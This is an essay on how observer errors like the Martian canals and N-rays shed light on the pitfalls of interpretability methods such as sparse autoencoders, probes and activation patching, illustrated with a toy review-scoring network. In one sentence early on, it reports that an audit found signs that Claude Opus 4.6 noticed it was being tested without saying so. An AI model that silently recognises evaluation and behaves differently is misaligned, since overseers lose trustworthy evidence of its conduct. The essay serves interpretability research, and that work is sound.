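# What Martian canals, N-rays and similar observer errors teach about reading neural network internals

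## How researchers read a neural network, and how an observer can be wrong

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set by an automatic training process. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, nobody can look up in the code why a network gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the network's internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes this work as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

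The field depends on observation, and trained observers have sometimes made serious mistakes. In the decades around 1900, astronomers mapped a web of fine lines on Mars, which *Mars Before the Space Age* (2008) attributes to the human mind working at the limit of what it can perceive. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of physicists investigated them and many reported seeing their effects, but by 1905, according to *A Sense of Crisis* (2012), the consensus was that N-rays did not exist. Interpretability researchers use very different instruments. Whether those instruments can mislead competent people in similar ways, and which tests would catch the errors, are open and fairly practical questions.

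This matters in practice because AI companies now use internal readings when they judge whether a model is safe. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needs interpretability for "present-day safety work", including investigations of why a model misbehaved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they used a tool that turns internal states into text during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found signs that the model had detected that it was being tested but had not written this.

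### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented network that scores film reviews. Its input is three numbers, each 0 or 1: *p* for whether the review contains praise, *c* for whether it contains a complaint, and *m* for whether it mentions music. (A real network would start from the words.) Between input and output sit two units, A and B. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, in real networks usually after some simple fixed step such as replacing negative totals with zero. Suppose training has arrived at this:

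A = *p* + *m*

B = *c* + *m*

score = A − B

A score above zero marks a favourable review. Six reviews give these values:

| Review | Unit A | Unit B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A dull film" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "A film with music" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Wonderful music" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Dull music" | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| "Wonderful cast, dull plot" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A unit's *activation* is the number it takes on for a given input. With two units, each review becomes a point on a plane. With a layer of five thousand units, each input becomes a point in a five-thousand-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

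A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in that space. Here praise moves the point along the A axis, a complaint along the B axis, and a mention of music along the diagonal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that interpretability papers also use the word for single neurons and parts of circuits, among other things, and traces the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

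The toy network has three features and only two units. Packing in more features than units is called *superposition*, and it is the main reason single neurons are hard to read. Unit A responds to both praise and music, which have no particular connection, so no simple name fits it. The network also loses information, because the third and last reviews produce the same values of A and B, and no method that uses only those values can distinguish them. Superposition in large networks is a hypothesis, but geometry gives a reason to take it seriously. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and features along such directions barely interfere with one another as long as few are present at once.

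### The instruments

Early interpretability work mostly looked at single units. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most. For unit A, the top input is "Wonderful music", with an activation of 2. With image networks, researchers can also build an input from scratch by adjusting the pixels to maximise the unit's activation. They call the resulting picture a feature visualisation.

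A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. One could use the rule "A + B is greater than 1.5" to test whether the toy network registers music. The rule is right for the first five reviews in the table and wrong for the sixth. If one review in fifty is a mixed review without music, the probe is right 98 per cent of the time.

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. On a photograph it looks like a heat map laid over the pixels. For the toy network, the score is (*p* + *m*) − (*c* + *m*) = *p* − *c*, so the map would mark "wonderful" as pushing the score up and "dull" as pushing it down, and would leave "music" blank.

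*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, which rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary too. Researchers call an entry a latent, and then try to label it as a feature. The method starts from an assumption that *Methodological disaster zone* spells out: the network stores at least some of its features as directions, which may overlap, so each dictionary entry is a candidate for one of them. In a common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

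loss = (distance between the original and the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the entries in use)

The first term favors accuracy, the second favors sums that use few entries with small coefficients, and λ sets the balance. A good dictionary for the toy network has three entries, which point along A, B and the diagonal and match praise, complaint and music respectively. This is a success because the dictionary has an entry for music even though no single unit stands for it.

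A larger dictionary would give a different answer, though. With all entries scaled to length 1, the strengths for "Wonderful music" add up to 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 when the SAE builds it from praise and music. A single entry pointing straight at (2, 1) needs a strength of only 2.24. An SAE with room for five entries would therefore lower its total strength by adding one for praised music and another for panned music. Neither dictionary is wrong about the activations. More generally, SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

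With all of these methods, researchers only observe the network. In *activation patching*, they intervene by replacing an activation with one from another input and checking whether the output changes. For example, the network gives "A dull film" a score of −1. If researchers run it on that review again but give unit A the value it had for "A wonderful film", the score rises to 0. If they also replace unit B's value in the same way, the score rises to 1. Both units therefore contribute to the difference between the two reviews' scores.

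Researchers combine the results of many such experiments to assemble a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that they think produces one behaviour. A proposed circuit for recognising praise might run from *p* through unit A to the score, with unit B switched off. A circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour. On "A wonderful film", the circuit and the full network both give a score of 1, so they match perfectly.

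### Four kinds of error

Each of these instruments can give a result that is wrong, or correct but misleading. It helps to distinguish four errors, because a test that exposes one may miss another.

An observer can find a real pattern and misdescribe it. Someone who studies only the reviews that excite unit A most will see praise for film music in every one and name the unit after it. The unit does respond to those reviews, but it also responds at half strength to any praise and to complaints about music, as the reviews that excite it moderately would have shown. Hu and colleagues retell a long episode in neuroscience as a warning about this kind of error. Neurons that respond to faces seemed at first to explain how the brain represents objects. Later experiments that stimulated or silenced these cells confirmed that they play a part in seeing faces, but the account of them changed as researchers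 turned from the tuning of single cells to the information that many cells carry jointly. Some of the Martian canals may be another example, since *Mars Before the Space Age* allows that roughly aligned spots and streaks lay behind a few of the lines.

An *artefact* is apparent structure that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis. The SAE produces one for the review "Wonderful cast, dull plot". It could rebuild the point (1, 1) from the praise and complaint entries, with activations totalling 2, or from the music entry alone, with an activation of 1.41. Training favours the smaller total, so the music entry activates for a review that doesn't mention music. Feature visualisations can mislead in a similar way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks for which the method shows arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network handles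 natural images. They designed those networks to fool the method, so the result shows that a convincing picture can be uninformative, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks. The standard check is to run the same analysis on a *null system*, which is something that certainly lacks the structure, such as a network with random weights, and see whether the structure still appears.

Readers can also mistake a selected example for a typical one. The praise circuit was perfect on "A wonderful film". But on "Wonderful music" it gives 2 where the full network gives 1, and it rates "A film with music" as favourable when the network is neutral. A paper that showed only the first case could mislead readers without stating anything false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions built from individual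 examples, and that in some cases this had already caused "illusory progress". The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026) calls Anthropic's best-known SAE feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, cherry-picked, and claims that for every clean example there are hundreds or thousands of senseless text sequences. Drawing cases at random would settle whether the clean examples are typical, provided the researchers publish what they drew.

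The last error is the hardest to spot, because the measurement is correct and only the claim goes too far. The music probe is right 98 per cent of the time, so the network does contain information about music. But *m* cancels out of the score, so it would be wrong to claim that the network uses this information when it scores a review. Hu and colleagues cite the same gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

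Intervening reduces the risk of this error but doesn't eliminate it. In the intact network, unit B exactly offsets the effect that a mention of music has through unit A. If a researcher runs the network on "A wonderful film" but swaps in unit A's activation from "Wonderful music", the score doubles from 1 to 2, and mentioning music wrongly appears to make a review more favourable. Animal experiments have the same problem. Hu and colleagues report that a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain song region, but soon recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so its effect is weaker evidence of what the region does than it first appears. In neural networks too, when researchers disable some components, later ones can partly make up for the loss.

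Agreement between observers does little to protect against most of these errors. A hundred researchers who apply the same SAE to the same network will all find music in the mixed review. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the deepest difficulty is *identifiability*. A question is identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer. When several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, researchers cannot tell which is right by collecting more data of the same kind. The third and sixth reviews in the table are a small example of this problem.

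### Which comparisons with history are new

Interpretability researchers have also looked to history for warnings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. Hu and colleagues use the history of selective neurons. An essay in The Ideas Letter uses intelligence testing, where psychologists extracted a single factor, *g*, from the correlations between test scores and then treated it as a thing inside people's heads. Almost any set of measurements will yield a factor like this, so finding one proves little, and the essay describes SAEs as a modern form of the same technique. The comparison is a fair warning about naming latents, but it is weaker in another respect, because researchers can increase a latent's activation and watch the output change, which nobody could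 do with *g*.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) uses the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. The comparison is more about whether models reach correct answers through incidental cues than about how researchers misread models.

N-rays appear at least once in the machine learning literature. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) mentions them in one sentence, as a case of enthusiasm and undisciplined scholarship leading a whole community astray. It criticizes papers that present speculation as explanation, or that never test which of several changes produced an improvement, but it does not apply the N-ray case to the insides of networks. There seems to be no published comparison between the canals of Mars and neural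 networks. Both comparisons, as applied to network internals, therefore originate in this report, and critics in the field have not tested them.

The salmon result came from a failure to correct for the thousands of comparisons that the analysis made at once. The Martian canals and Blondlot's N-rays illustrate a different weakness, because a person had to decide what a faint impression amounted to. Interpretability involves both computation and judgment. A computer trains the SAE, and then a person, or increasingly another language model, looks over a few dozen snippets of text and decides what to call the latent.

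## The canals of Mars: observers' drawings and the classroom experiment

Mars and Earth come close together about every two years. Even then, Mars is a tiny disc in a telescope, and moving air makes its image tremble. The approach of September 1877 was unusually close. Giovanni Schiaparelli, the director of the observatory in Milan, used it to test a 22-centimetre refractor (a telescope with a lens instead of a mirror) and ended up drawing a new map of the planet.

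Most of Schiaparelli's map was reliable. Sheehan explains in *The Planet Mars* that he didn't trust his eye to place the main markings, so he measured the latitude and longitude of 62 points with a micrometer, a set of fine wires that an observer lines up with the image. He drew the thin lines from memory, though he had trained as a draughtsman and was good at recording fleeting views. On two or three occasions in October, the air went perfectly still and he briefly saw far more than usual. By his own account, the details were so small and the moments so short that he could not form "a stable and sure impression" of the lines. He saw only one or two lines at a time, and the network appeared only on the map, where he combined the results of many nights.

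Schiaparelli called the lines *canali*, which can mean channels or canals, and took them for natural features. English writers chose "canals". Schiaparelli also named the lines, many after real and legendary rivers, so anyone with his map knew what to look for and where. For some years nobody else saw them. Then, according to *The Question of Life on Mars* (1908), a review article in the *Edinburgh Review*, other observers gradually confirmed his results. Among them were Henri Perrotin and Louis Thollon, who used one of the largest telescopes of the time, at Nice. The observers used different instruments, but they could all consult the same map.

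Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian, built an observatory at Flagstaff, Arizona, for Mars's close approach in 1894. In a lecture that May, before he had looked at Mars from there, he said the lines were probably the work of intelligent beings. According to his notes, quoted in Sheehan's *The Planet Mars*, he saw his first canal on 7 June and glimpsed it double two days later, but on 19 June he could not see any, however hard he tried. After he returned in August he drew them in large numbers, and he and his assistants eventually counted about 400. He concluded that Martians had built them to carry water from the melting polar caps to a drying planet.

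Notes like these are hard to interpret, because people do learn to see faint things that are really there, and the early failures would look the same whether or not the things were real. Lowell described this learning in a passage that the *Edinburgh Review* reprinted with approval. In his account, a thread appears on the disc and vanishes before the observer can place it, and he doubts his eyes. But if he persists, "backed by the knowledge of what he is to see", the thread returns more often and in more detail, until he is sure of it.

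Lowell's staff at Flagstaff did not all learn to draw Mars as he did. Sheehan (2019), in *Treading Carefully*, compares their drawings. Earl Slipher, who joined in the years after 1905, made drawings almost indistinguishable from Lowell's. His older brother Vesto Slipher and their colleague Carl Lampland drew only a few diffuse bands and streaks. Sheehan rates Vesto and Lampland as poor visual observers of Mars, which may be fair, but they worked for the same man at the same observatory as Earl.

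### A planet on a classroom wall

Walter Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, suggested in 1894 that the canals were the sum of many details too small to see separately. Between July 1902 and May 1903, he and J. E. Evans tested the idea on boys at the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, most of them twelve to fourteen years old. Their paper, *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (1903), states that the boys knew nothing about how Mars looks through a telescope or about the argument over its markings.

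The procedure was simple. The experimenters hung up a disc between three and just over six inches wide, with a picture of Mars on it, and seated about twenty boys at measured distances. Each boy had a sheet of paper with a blank circle, and the experimenters told him to draw everything he could see and be sure of. They gave no hint about lines or dots, and they watched to make sure that nobody copied. Over thirteen experiments they varied what was on the disc. Five of the discs show the range:

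| Marks on the disc, besides the main dark areas | Boys | What they drew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | No canals |
| Six black dots | 20 | Five boys, all in the same row, joined dots with fine straight lines |
| The dark spots ("oases") from one of Lowell's maps, and three short, faint canals | 20 | Every boy added canals that were not on the disc |
| Short wavy lines around the places of the missing oases | 10 | Seven boys drew canals, one of them about eighteen; the three at the back drew little beyond one long curve |
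| Lowell's canals, without the oases | 11 | Ten boys drew the canals |

The first row matters as much as the others because it tests a rival theory, that the outlines of the dark areas were enough to suggest canals. The disc in that row had only outlines, and nobody drew any canals. So the boys drew lines only when the disc had something on it for them to misread. The third row is weaker evidence than it appears in the paper's summary, where Evans and Maunder describe the disc as having no canals. It had three faint ones, and a boy who noticed them had been given an example of what a canal looks like.

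The disc on the classroom wall had at least about the same apparent size as Mars in a telescope's eyepiece. When Mars was 21 seconds of arc across in October 1877, Schiaparelli's usual magnification of 322 made it look 21 × 322 ÷ 60 = 113 minutes of arc wide (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). A boy 17 feet from a disc of six and a quarter inches saw it as 105 minutes wide. By the following February, Mars was only 5.7 seconds across, and a magnification of 468 made it look 44 minutes wide, close to the 48 minutes of the disc seen from the back row.

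The most informative disc carried small irregular marks, scattered at random, and some winding, river-like ones. Evans and Maunder had based it on a drawing by Schiaparelli and left out all his canals. They showed it in four of the experiments and counted the canals that the boys drew:

| Distance from the disc (feet) | Drawings | Canals drawn | Canals per boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
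| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.00 |
| 25½ | 3 | 15 | 5.00 |
| 28½ | 8 | 21 | 2.63 |
| 33½ | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 37½ | 11 | 14 | 1.27 |

Evans and Maunder's explanation was that canals appear just beyond the distance at which the eye can separate the marks. Up close, a boy sees a wriggling line or a few dots and draws them. From far away, he sees no trace of the marks. In between, he can tell that something is there but not what it is, and it looks like a fine line.

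The evidence for this is weaker than the table makes it look. The peak is based on three drawings and the dip at 15 feet on two. Larger groups give a more reliable comparison. The 25 drawings made from 17 to 25½ feet average 3.7 canals, while the 20 made from 33½ feet and beyond average 1.5. However, 16 of the 55 drawings were second attempts by boys whom the experimenters had moved closer after a first try at the same disc. Practice made the boys readier to draw canals, so it may explain part of the surplus in the nearer rows. The number of canals probably does fall with distance, since most boys in the back row drew nothing like a canal on their first attempt, but the exact shape of the curve is unknown.

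Some of the boys' canals matched named ones on the charts of Mars, which is less surprising given that the experimenters had run some of the river-like marks into bays where Schiaparelli's canals began. The unplanned errors are more informative. Three boys added the same short canal, which was on no chart, and Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after one of them. Eleven boys replaced a shaded patch with a canal that Schiaparelli had mapped there, and only three clearly drew a patch.

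### Skill, practice and agreement

Evans and Maunder reported three further findings, and each removes a reason that people had for trusting the maps.

The boys who copied the main features most accurately also drew the most canals. A boy has to pick up some trace of the small marks before his eye can join them, and a boy with poor sight or little patience leaves the area blank. If the same is true of observers at the telescope, selecting those with the best record on easy features would not have eliminated the canals and might have produced more of them.

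Practice had a similar effect. The experimenters moved seven boys to the back row after they had drawn the disc from nearer, and these boys found many more canals there than the row's first occupants had. Memory can't explain all of it, because one boy drew a canal that he had not drawn before. Canals on Mars became more numerous and more definite as an observer gained experience, and Lowell took this as a sign that they were real. But practice also led the boys to find more canals on a disc that had none.

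The most important finding is that the boys, on the whole, agreed better about the canals than about the broad features of the disc. They sat apart, did not confer and had no map, yet they converged on lines that were not there because they were all looking at the same small marks with the same kind of visual system. Agreement between independent observers shows that their impressions have a common cause, which may be a line on the planet or a shared illusion.

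Evans and Maunder gave no figures for the first and third of these findings. They did their own comparison of the drawings, and they knew which result would help their case.

### The disc with real lines

In Experiment 12 the disc did have canals, copied from Lowell's drawing, and ten of the eleven boys drew them without hesitation. The eleventh shaded the whole region. This was a *positive control*, a trial in which the structure is known to be present, and Evans and Maunder thought it exceedingly important. They pointed out that a person can see a line far narrower than the smallest visible dot. If Mars had lines like those on the charts, every observer would have seen them, and there would have been no controversy.

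Lowell's measurements support the premise. He had a telegraph wire stretched against the sky, walked away from it, and found that he and his colleagues could still see it with certainty when it was 0.69 seconds of arc wide. The Greenwich boys began to miss black dots when the dots were about 40 or 50 seconds wide. A dark line on a bright background is therefore visible at about a fiftieth of the width of a dot, although the two tests used different people and lighting.

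The conclusion is shakier because the experimenters chose how dark to make the lines in Experiment 12, and the boys looked at them in a well-lit room through a few yards of still air. A canal on Mars might be much fainter, and the Earth's atmosphere might hide it for all but a few seconds a night. The experiment shows that the boys could report lines when there were lines, but not how conspicuous a Martian canal would have to be.

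Nearly all the boys drew canals when the disc had them, and with the right sort of small marks nearly all of them drew canals when it didn't. A drawing of a canal is about equally likely in both cases, so it is poor evidence for either. Evans and Maunder ended by calling the canals "lines which our experiments compel us to declare non-existent", but no schoolroom experiment could establish that. They had proved that the illusion was possible and fairly easy to produce, which did not rule out real canals on Mars.

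### Lowell's replies

Lowell saw the gap in the argument and wrote that just because a man may see stars without looking at the sky, it does not follow that there are no stars. His logic was right, and the reviewer in the *Edinburgh Review* called this "a very fair answer". Lowell also suspected that someone had asked the boys leading questions, and complained that nobody knew what instructions they had received, although Evans and Maunder had printed the instructions.

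Lowell added that Camille Flammarion, the French astronomer and popular writer, had repeated the experiment with French schoolboys and had even put spaced dots on the disc where the canals should go, and that not one boy drew a line. The *Edinburgh Review* repeated this in Lowell's words. Neither account gives the number of boys, the size of the disc or the distances, so we cannot tell whether the boys sat where the illusion occurs. In Evans and Maunder's own trials, fifteen of twenty boys drew no canals with six dots, and sixteen of eighteen drew none with nine. A class that joined no dots would not be far out of line with those results. If Lowell described it correctly, Flammarion's trial is a reason to doubt that the illusion is automatic, but it hardly shows that the illusion does not occur.

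Lowell's more serious objection was that the classroom result applied only at the limit of vision, whereas the canals, when well seen, were easily visible. If so, the boys' errors were irrelevant. But this reply left him facing the problem raised by Experiment 12. Canals that bold should have been visible to any good observer with a good telescope, and Edward Barnard, perhaps the most respected observer of the day, never saw one.

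Lowell explained the disagreement by arguing that the air was steady enough at only a few sites, and that Flagstaff was the best of them. The argument was reasonable, since steady air matters more than almost anything else in observing planets, but it was also very convenient, because it disqualified nearly everyone who disagreed with him. Barnard was harder to dismiss, and the *Edinburgh Review* conceded that he had worked under comparable conditions at the Lick Observatory in California. Lowell's assistant Andrew Douglass had meanwhile noticed a problem with the double canals, the pairs of parallel lines that Schiaparelli had first reported and Lowell had confirmed, which were common in poor air but seldom appeared when it was steady.

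Lowell deserves some credit for testing himself. He admitted that at the limit of vision people see lines that are not there. In his trials with the wire, observers could tell a real wire from an imaginary one as long as the real one was at least 0.69 seconds of arc wide. He wrote that an illusory line lacks "the sense of reality". But this trains an observer to recognise only the false lines that appear when there is nothing to see. The boys' lines arose from real marks that they could not resolve, and nothing suggests that those lines felt any less real.

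Douglass ran the better test, in which he set up artificial planets at a distance, drew what he saw through a telescope, and compared the drawings with the planets themselves. Much of the detail he had drawn was not there. Sheehan reports that Lowell ordered him to stop because the work cast doubt on the observatory's publications, and later allowed him to resume. When Lowell returned to Flagstaff in 1901 after a long illness, he sketched one of the artificial planets himself and drew a double line where there was a shaded area.

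That result should have carried a lot of weight, because in this case somebody knew the correct answer. Lowell dismissed Douglass that July, after reading a private letter in which Douglass complained about Lowell's methods. Douglass drew many canals on Mars until he changed his mind about them, and then he drew none. Sheehan treats this as a liberation from Lowell's influence. It could equally mean that doubt affects a drawing as much as belief does, in which case the later drawings are no better evidence than the earlier ones.

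Photographs seemed to offer evidence that didn't depend on an observer's drawing. In 1905 Lampland, using a camera he had designed, took photographs of Mars that appeared to show some of the canals. Lowell presented them to the Royal Society in *First photographs of the canals of Mars* (1906) as "objective proof of their reality". The astronomer Huggins (1905), in *Referee's report by William Huggins*, favoured publication if the printer could reproduce the small prints well enough, and noted that without the photographs the paper would mostly repeat what Lowell had already published.

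The problem with the photographs was their small size. Scientific American's *The Latest Photograph of the Planet Mars* reports that critics compared Lowell's 1907 pictures to the head of a pin and doubted that anyone could make out much detail on them. The same article states that newer photographs had established the canals "beyond a doubt". Ptak (2018), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, judges that the 1905 pictures were good enough to show that something was there, but not to prove Lowell's point. That seems right, because a row of dark patches too small for the camera to separate would also leave a streak on the plate, and somebody still had to decide whether a grey speck was a line.

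### The spokes of Venus

Lowell also saw lines on Venus. In the autumn of 1896, using his new 24-inch refractor, he saw dark streaks that radiated from a centre like the spokes of a wheel. He called them surprisingly distinct, drew a map and named the features. Hardly anyone outside Flagstaff could see them. Thick cloud covers Venus, so Lowell could not have been seeing its surface.

Venus is so bright that Lowell covered most of the telescope's lens, leaving an opening of only 1.6 to 3 inches. The width of the beam entering the eye is the width of the opening divided by the magnification, which was 140, so the beam was between 0.29 and 0.54 millimetres across. Such a narrow beam casts sharp shadows inside the eye. In 1897 Douglass described the result as a kind of spider's web and blamed irregularities in the eye's lens. A century later, Sheehan and his colleague Tom Dobbins argued that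 Lowell was seeing the shadows of the blood vessels in his own retina. A photograph of a retina closely resembles Lowell's map, with vessels that branch out from one point.

If they are right, the spokes were an artefact with no basis in the object. The spokes were also permanent and always in the same place, which Lowell considered proof that they were real. An observer could easily have checked by tilting his head or looking at another disc of the same brightness, because a pattern in the eye tilts with the head and appears on the other disc too.

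This explanation doesn't fully account for why other people at Flagstaff saw the spokes too. Lowell's secretary, Wrexie Leonard, drew them almost as boldly as he did, and his other assistants saw traces of them. When Barnard visited in 1898, he saw no markings on Venus, but a Mr Waterbury, observing there at the same time, easily saw "the usual Flagstaff markings". Retinal blood vessels don't form the same pattern in everyone, so suggestion probably played a part, as Sheehan also thinks.

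Lowell withdrew the spokes in print in 1902 and reinstated them the next year. He also drew lines on Mercury, the moons of Jupiter and Saturn itself, according to C-Lab's *Exploding the Myth of “Flagstaff Seeing”*. He insisted that these lines were nothing like the canals because they were hazier or more broken. But finding lines on nearly everything he looked at gave others good reason to doubt his observations, and critics did so at once. Captain William Noble told the Royal Astronomical Society in 1896 that Lowell might have looked at Mars until he had "got Mars on the brain".

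### A larger telescope and a spacecraft

On the night of 20 September 1909, Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through the 83-centimetre refractor at Meudon, near Paris, the largest in Europe. He had trained at Flammarion's observatory, and a chart he published in 1902 showed canals. Planète Mars' *Il y a 100 ans Eugene Antoniadi tuait les canaux* (2009) quotes his description of what he saw that night, an enormous amount of detail, motionless and stable, all of it irregular and natural-looking, with no trace of symmetry.

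This was strong evidence against the canals because the two theories had made opposite predictions. Lowell held that the lines grow finer and sharper as the view improves, while Maunder's theory implied that a good enough view would break them up into the small marks that compose them. The English observer Henry Pratt had seen a hint of this as early as 1877, when hazy streaks resolved into separate patches of shading in the moments when the view was best. At Meudon, this happened across the whole disc.

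The argument about air came up again. *Vision, Science and Literature, 1870–1920* quotes the objection that Meudon lay next to a large city, where the air is notoriously bad, and that a big lens collects so much light from Mars that the glare hides the detail. Both effects are real, but they blur an image, and it is hard to see how blurring could turn a few straight lines into a mass of fine, steady and irregular detail.

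Antoniadi's skill alone would not have settled the question, as his later work on Mercury shows. Schiaparelli had concluded in 1889 that Mercury rotates once every 88 days and always keeps the same face to the Sun. Antoniadi studied the planet from 1924 to 1929 with the same telescope at Meudon, confirmed the 88-day period and produced a nearly identical map. In 1965 radio astronomers found that Mercury actually rotates once every 58.65 days. Sheehan explains that Mercury happens to show much the same face each time it is well placed for observers in the northern hemisphere. Both men had therefore inferred the wrong rotation period from markings that were partly real. Sheehan thinks later observers then saw what the existing charts led them to expect.

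Early in 1965 many astronomers still accepted that Mars had some roughly straight markings. That July the American spacecraft Mariner 4 flew past and photographed craters and barren ground, but no canals. IMCCE's *Mars II*, a page by the French institute that calculates the positions of the planets, treats these pictures as the final confirmation of Antoniadi's conclusion. They covered only about one per cent of the surface, and later spacecraft mapped the rest. Mariner 4's pictures were better than any drawing because the camera was close enough to resolve the disputed markings, so nobody had to interpret a faint impression.

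Some of the canals correspond to real markings on Mars. In Astronomy's *Mind-altering Mars* (2021), the observer Stephen James O'Meara describes hunting for them in 2020 with a 3-inch telescope. The canal that Schiaparelli named Indus appeared as a thin, beaded line when O'Meara's attention wandered, and as a broad, uneven dark band when he looked straight at it. Two others seemed to run down from the tips of pointed dark areas, but he could find no linear marking on the planet to match them. So "illusion" covers two different errors here, seeing a real band as too narrow and seeing a line extend from a point where there was none.

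In 1908 a reviewer in the *Edinburgh Review* judged the evidence by counting observers. Barnard's failure to see canals was curious, the reviewer wrote, yet "we can hardly allow one negative result, however conspicuous, to outweigh many positive". This rule is sound when observers make their mistakes independently. If each of ten observers independently has an even chance of seeing a false line, all ten will see it about once in a thousand times. If one cause misleads them all, all ten will see it half the time, and a hundred more observers make no difference. The same reservation applies when several sparse autoencoders, trained on the same network, learn the same latents. The classroom experiment, five years before the review, had given the reviewer a reason to suspect a common cause. It could not show what was on Mars. For that, astronomers needed a view sharp enough to separate the small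 marks.

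## N-rays: what hidden changes to the apparatus revealed

René Blondlot, a professor of physics at Nancy in eastern France, announced N-rays in 1903. He was unusually good at delicate measurements. He had shown that an electrical signal travels along a wire at roughly the speed of light, which required comparing two sparks less than 1/150,000 of a second apart. The Brazilian historian Martins writes in *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot* that Blondlot's announcement of the rays could serve as a model of scientific method if the rays existed.

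### From X-rays to a new kind of light

At the time, physicists still disagreed about what X-rays were. If they were waves like light, it should be possible to polarise them, that is, to make all their vibrations lie in one plane. Blondlot looked for polarisation with a tiny electric spark, which seemed to get brighter when X-rays fell on it. The electric force in a spark acts along its length, so he thought the brightening might depend on which way the spark pointed.

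*"N" Rays* (Blondlot, 1905), a collection of Blondlot's papers, describes how the spark brightened in one position and stopped responding when he turned it through a right angle. Charles Barkla showed in 1906 that X-rays can be polarised, so the idea was sound. Blondlot then found that quartz and sugar seemed to twist the plane of vibration, as they do with light. Sheets of mica had an effect that, with light, occurs only because mica splits a beam and bends the two parts differently. But Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays, and several others had tried to bend X-rays and failed.

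To check, Blondlot put the spark to one side of a narrow beam and placed a quartz prism in the beam. The spark brightened, but not when he set the prism wrongly or replaced it with a flat plate. He concluded in March 1903 that the X-ray tube was giving off a second kind of radiation, which he later named N-rays after the city of Nancy.

Blondlot's reasoning was valid, and the flat plate was a sensible control. But every step relied on one person's judgment that a faint spark had changed, so more experiments of the same kind added no independent support. When the results conflicted with the known properties of X-rays, either the rays were a new kind or the detector was unreliable, and Blondlot pursued only the first possibility.

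### Brightness judged by eye

Over the next year he added detectors and sources. In place of the spark, he used a small gas flame or a thin strip of calcium sulphide, which glows in the dark after exposure to sunlight. He reported that gas lamps, the Sun and hardened steel all gave off N-rays, and that a steel knife from a Merovingian grave still did so after twelve centuries. He also reported that lead and the water in a damp cigarette paper stopped the rays, while aluminium, wood and black paper let them through.

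With all these detectors, an observer had to judge whether a faint light had become brighter. Instruments that didn't depend on this judgement found nothing. A thermopile, which turns heat into an electric current, did not react to N-rays, although it detected a candle 12 metres away. Blondlot also aimed the rays at a platinum wire kept at a dull red heat by an electric current. The wire seemed to brighten, so it should have become hotter, which would have raised its electrical resistance. His circuit could detect a rise of a sixtieth of a degree, but it showed no change. Blondlot concluded that N-rays make a wire brighter without heating it, though he could instead have concluded that the wire had not brightened.

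The German physicist Otto Lummer suggested in December 1903 that the changes in brightness took place in the observer's eye. Some parts of the retina respond to faint light better than others. In a dark room, a slight movement of the eye can shift the image of a dim light onto a more sensitive part, and the light then seems to brighten. Blondlot's own instructions could easily produce this effect, because he told observers to "see the source without looking at it" and to let their gaze rest vaguely to one side. For the changes to coincide with the rays, the observer also had to know when the rays were supposed to be on. He usually did, because he or somebody beside him was moving the lead.

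The theory also became harder to contradict. In February 1904 Blondlot reported a variety of N-rays that dim a light instead of brightening it. He also reported that ordinary N-rays dim a glowing screen for anyone who views it at a steep slant, and have no visible effect at angles between that and straight on. After that, a screen could brighten, dim or stay the same without counting against the rays. He warned that showing the experiments to an audience would be useless, because people in different seats would see contradictory effects.

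Blondlot's measurements of the rays impressed many physicists. He passed the rays through an aluminium prism, located the separate beams with a phosphorescent strip and calculated how strongly aluminium bends each one. For one beam the prism gave a refractive index of 1.68, and a lens at three different distances gave 1.67, 1.66 and 1.67. He also measured wavelengths with three different gratings. For the three beams he measured with every grating, the results differed by about 6, 8 and 14 per cent. John Burke, a Cambridge physicist who had seen no N-rays himself, thought these wavelengths left little doubt that the effect was objective.

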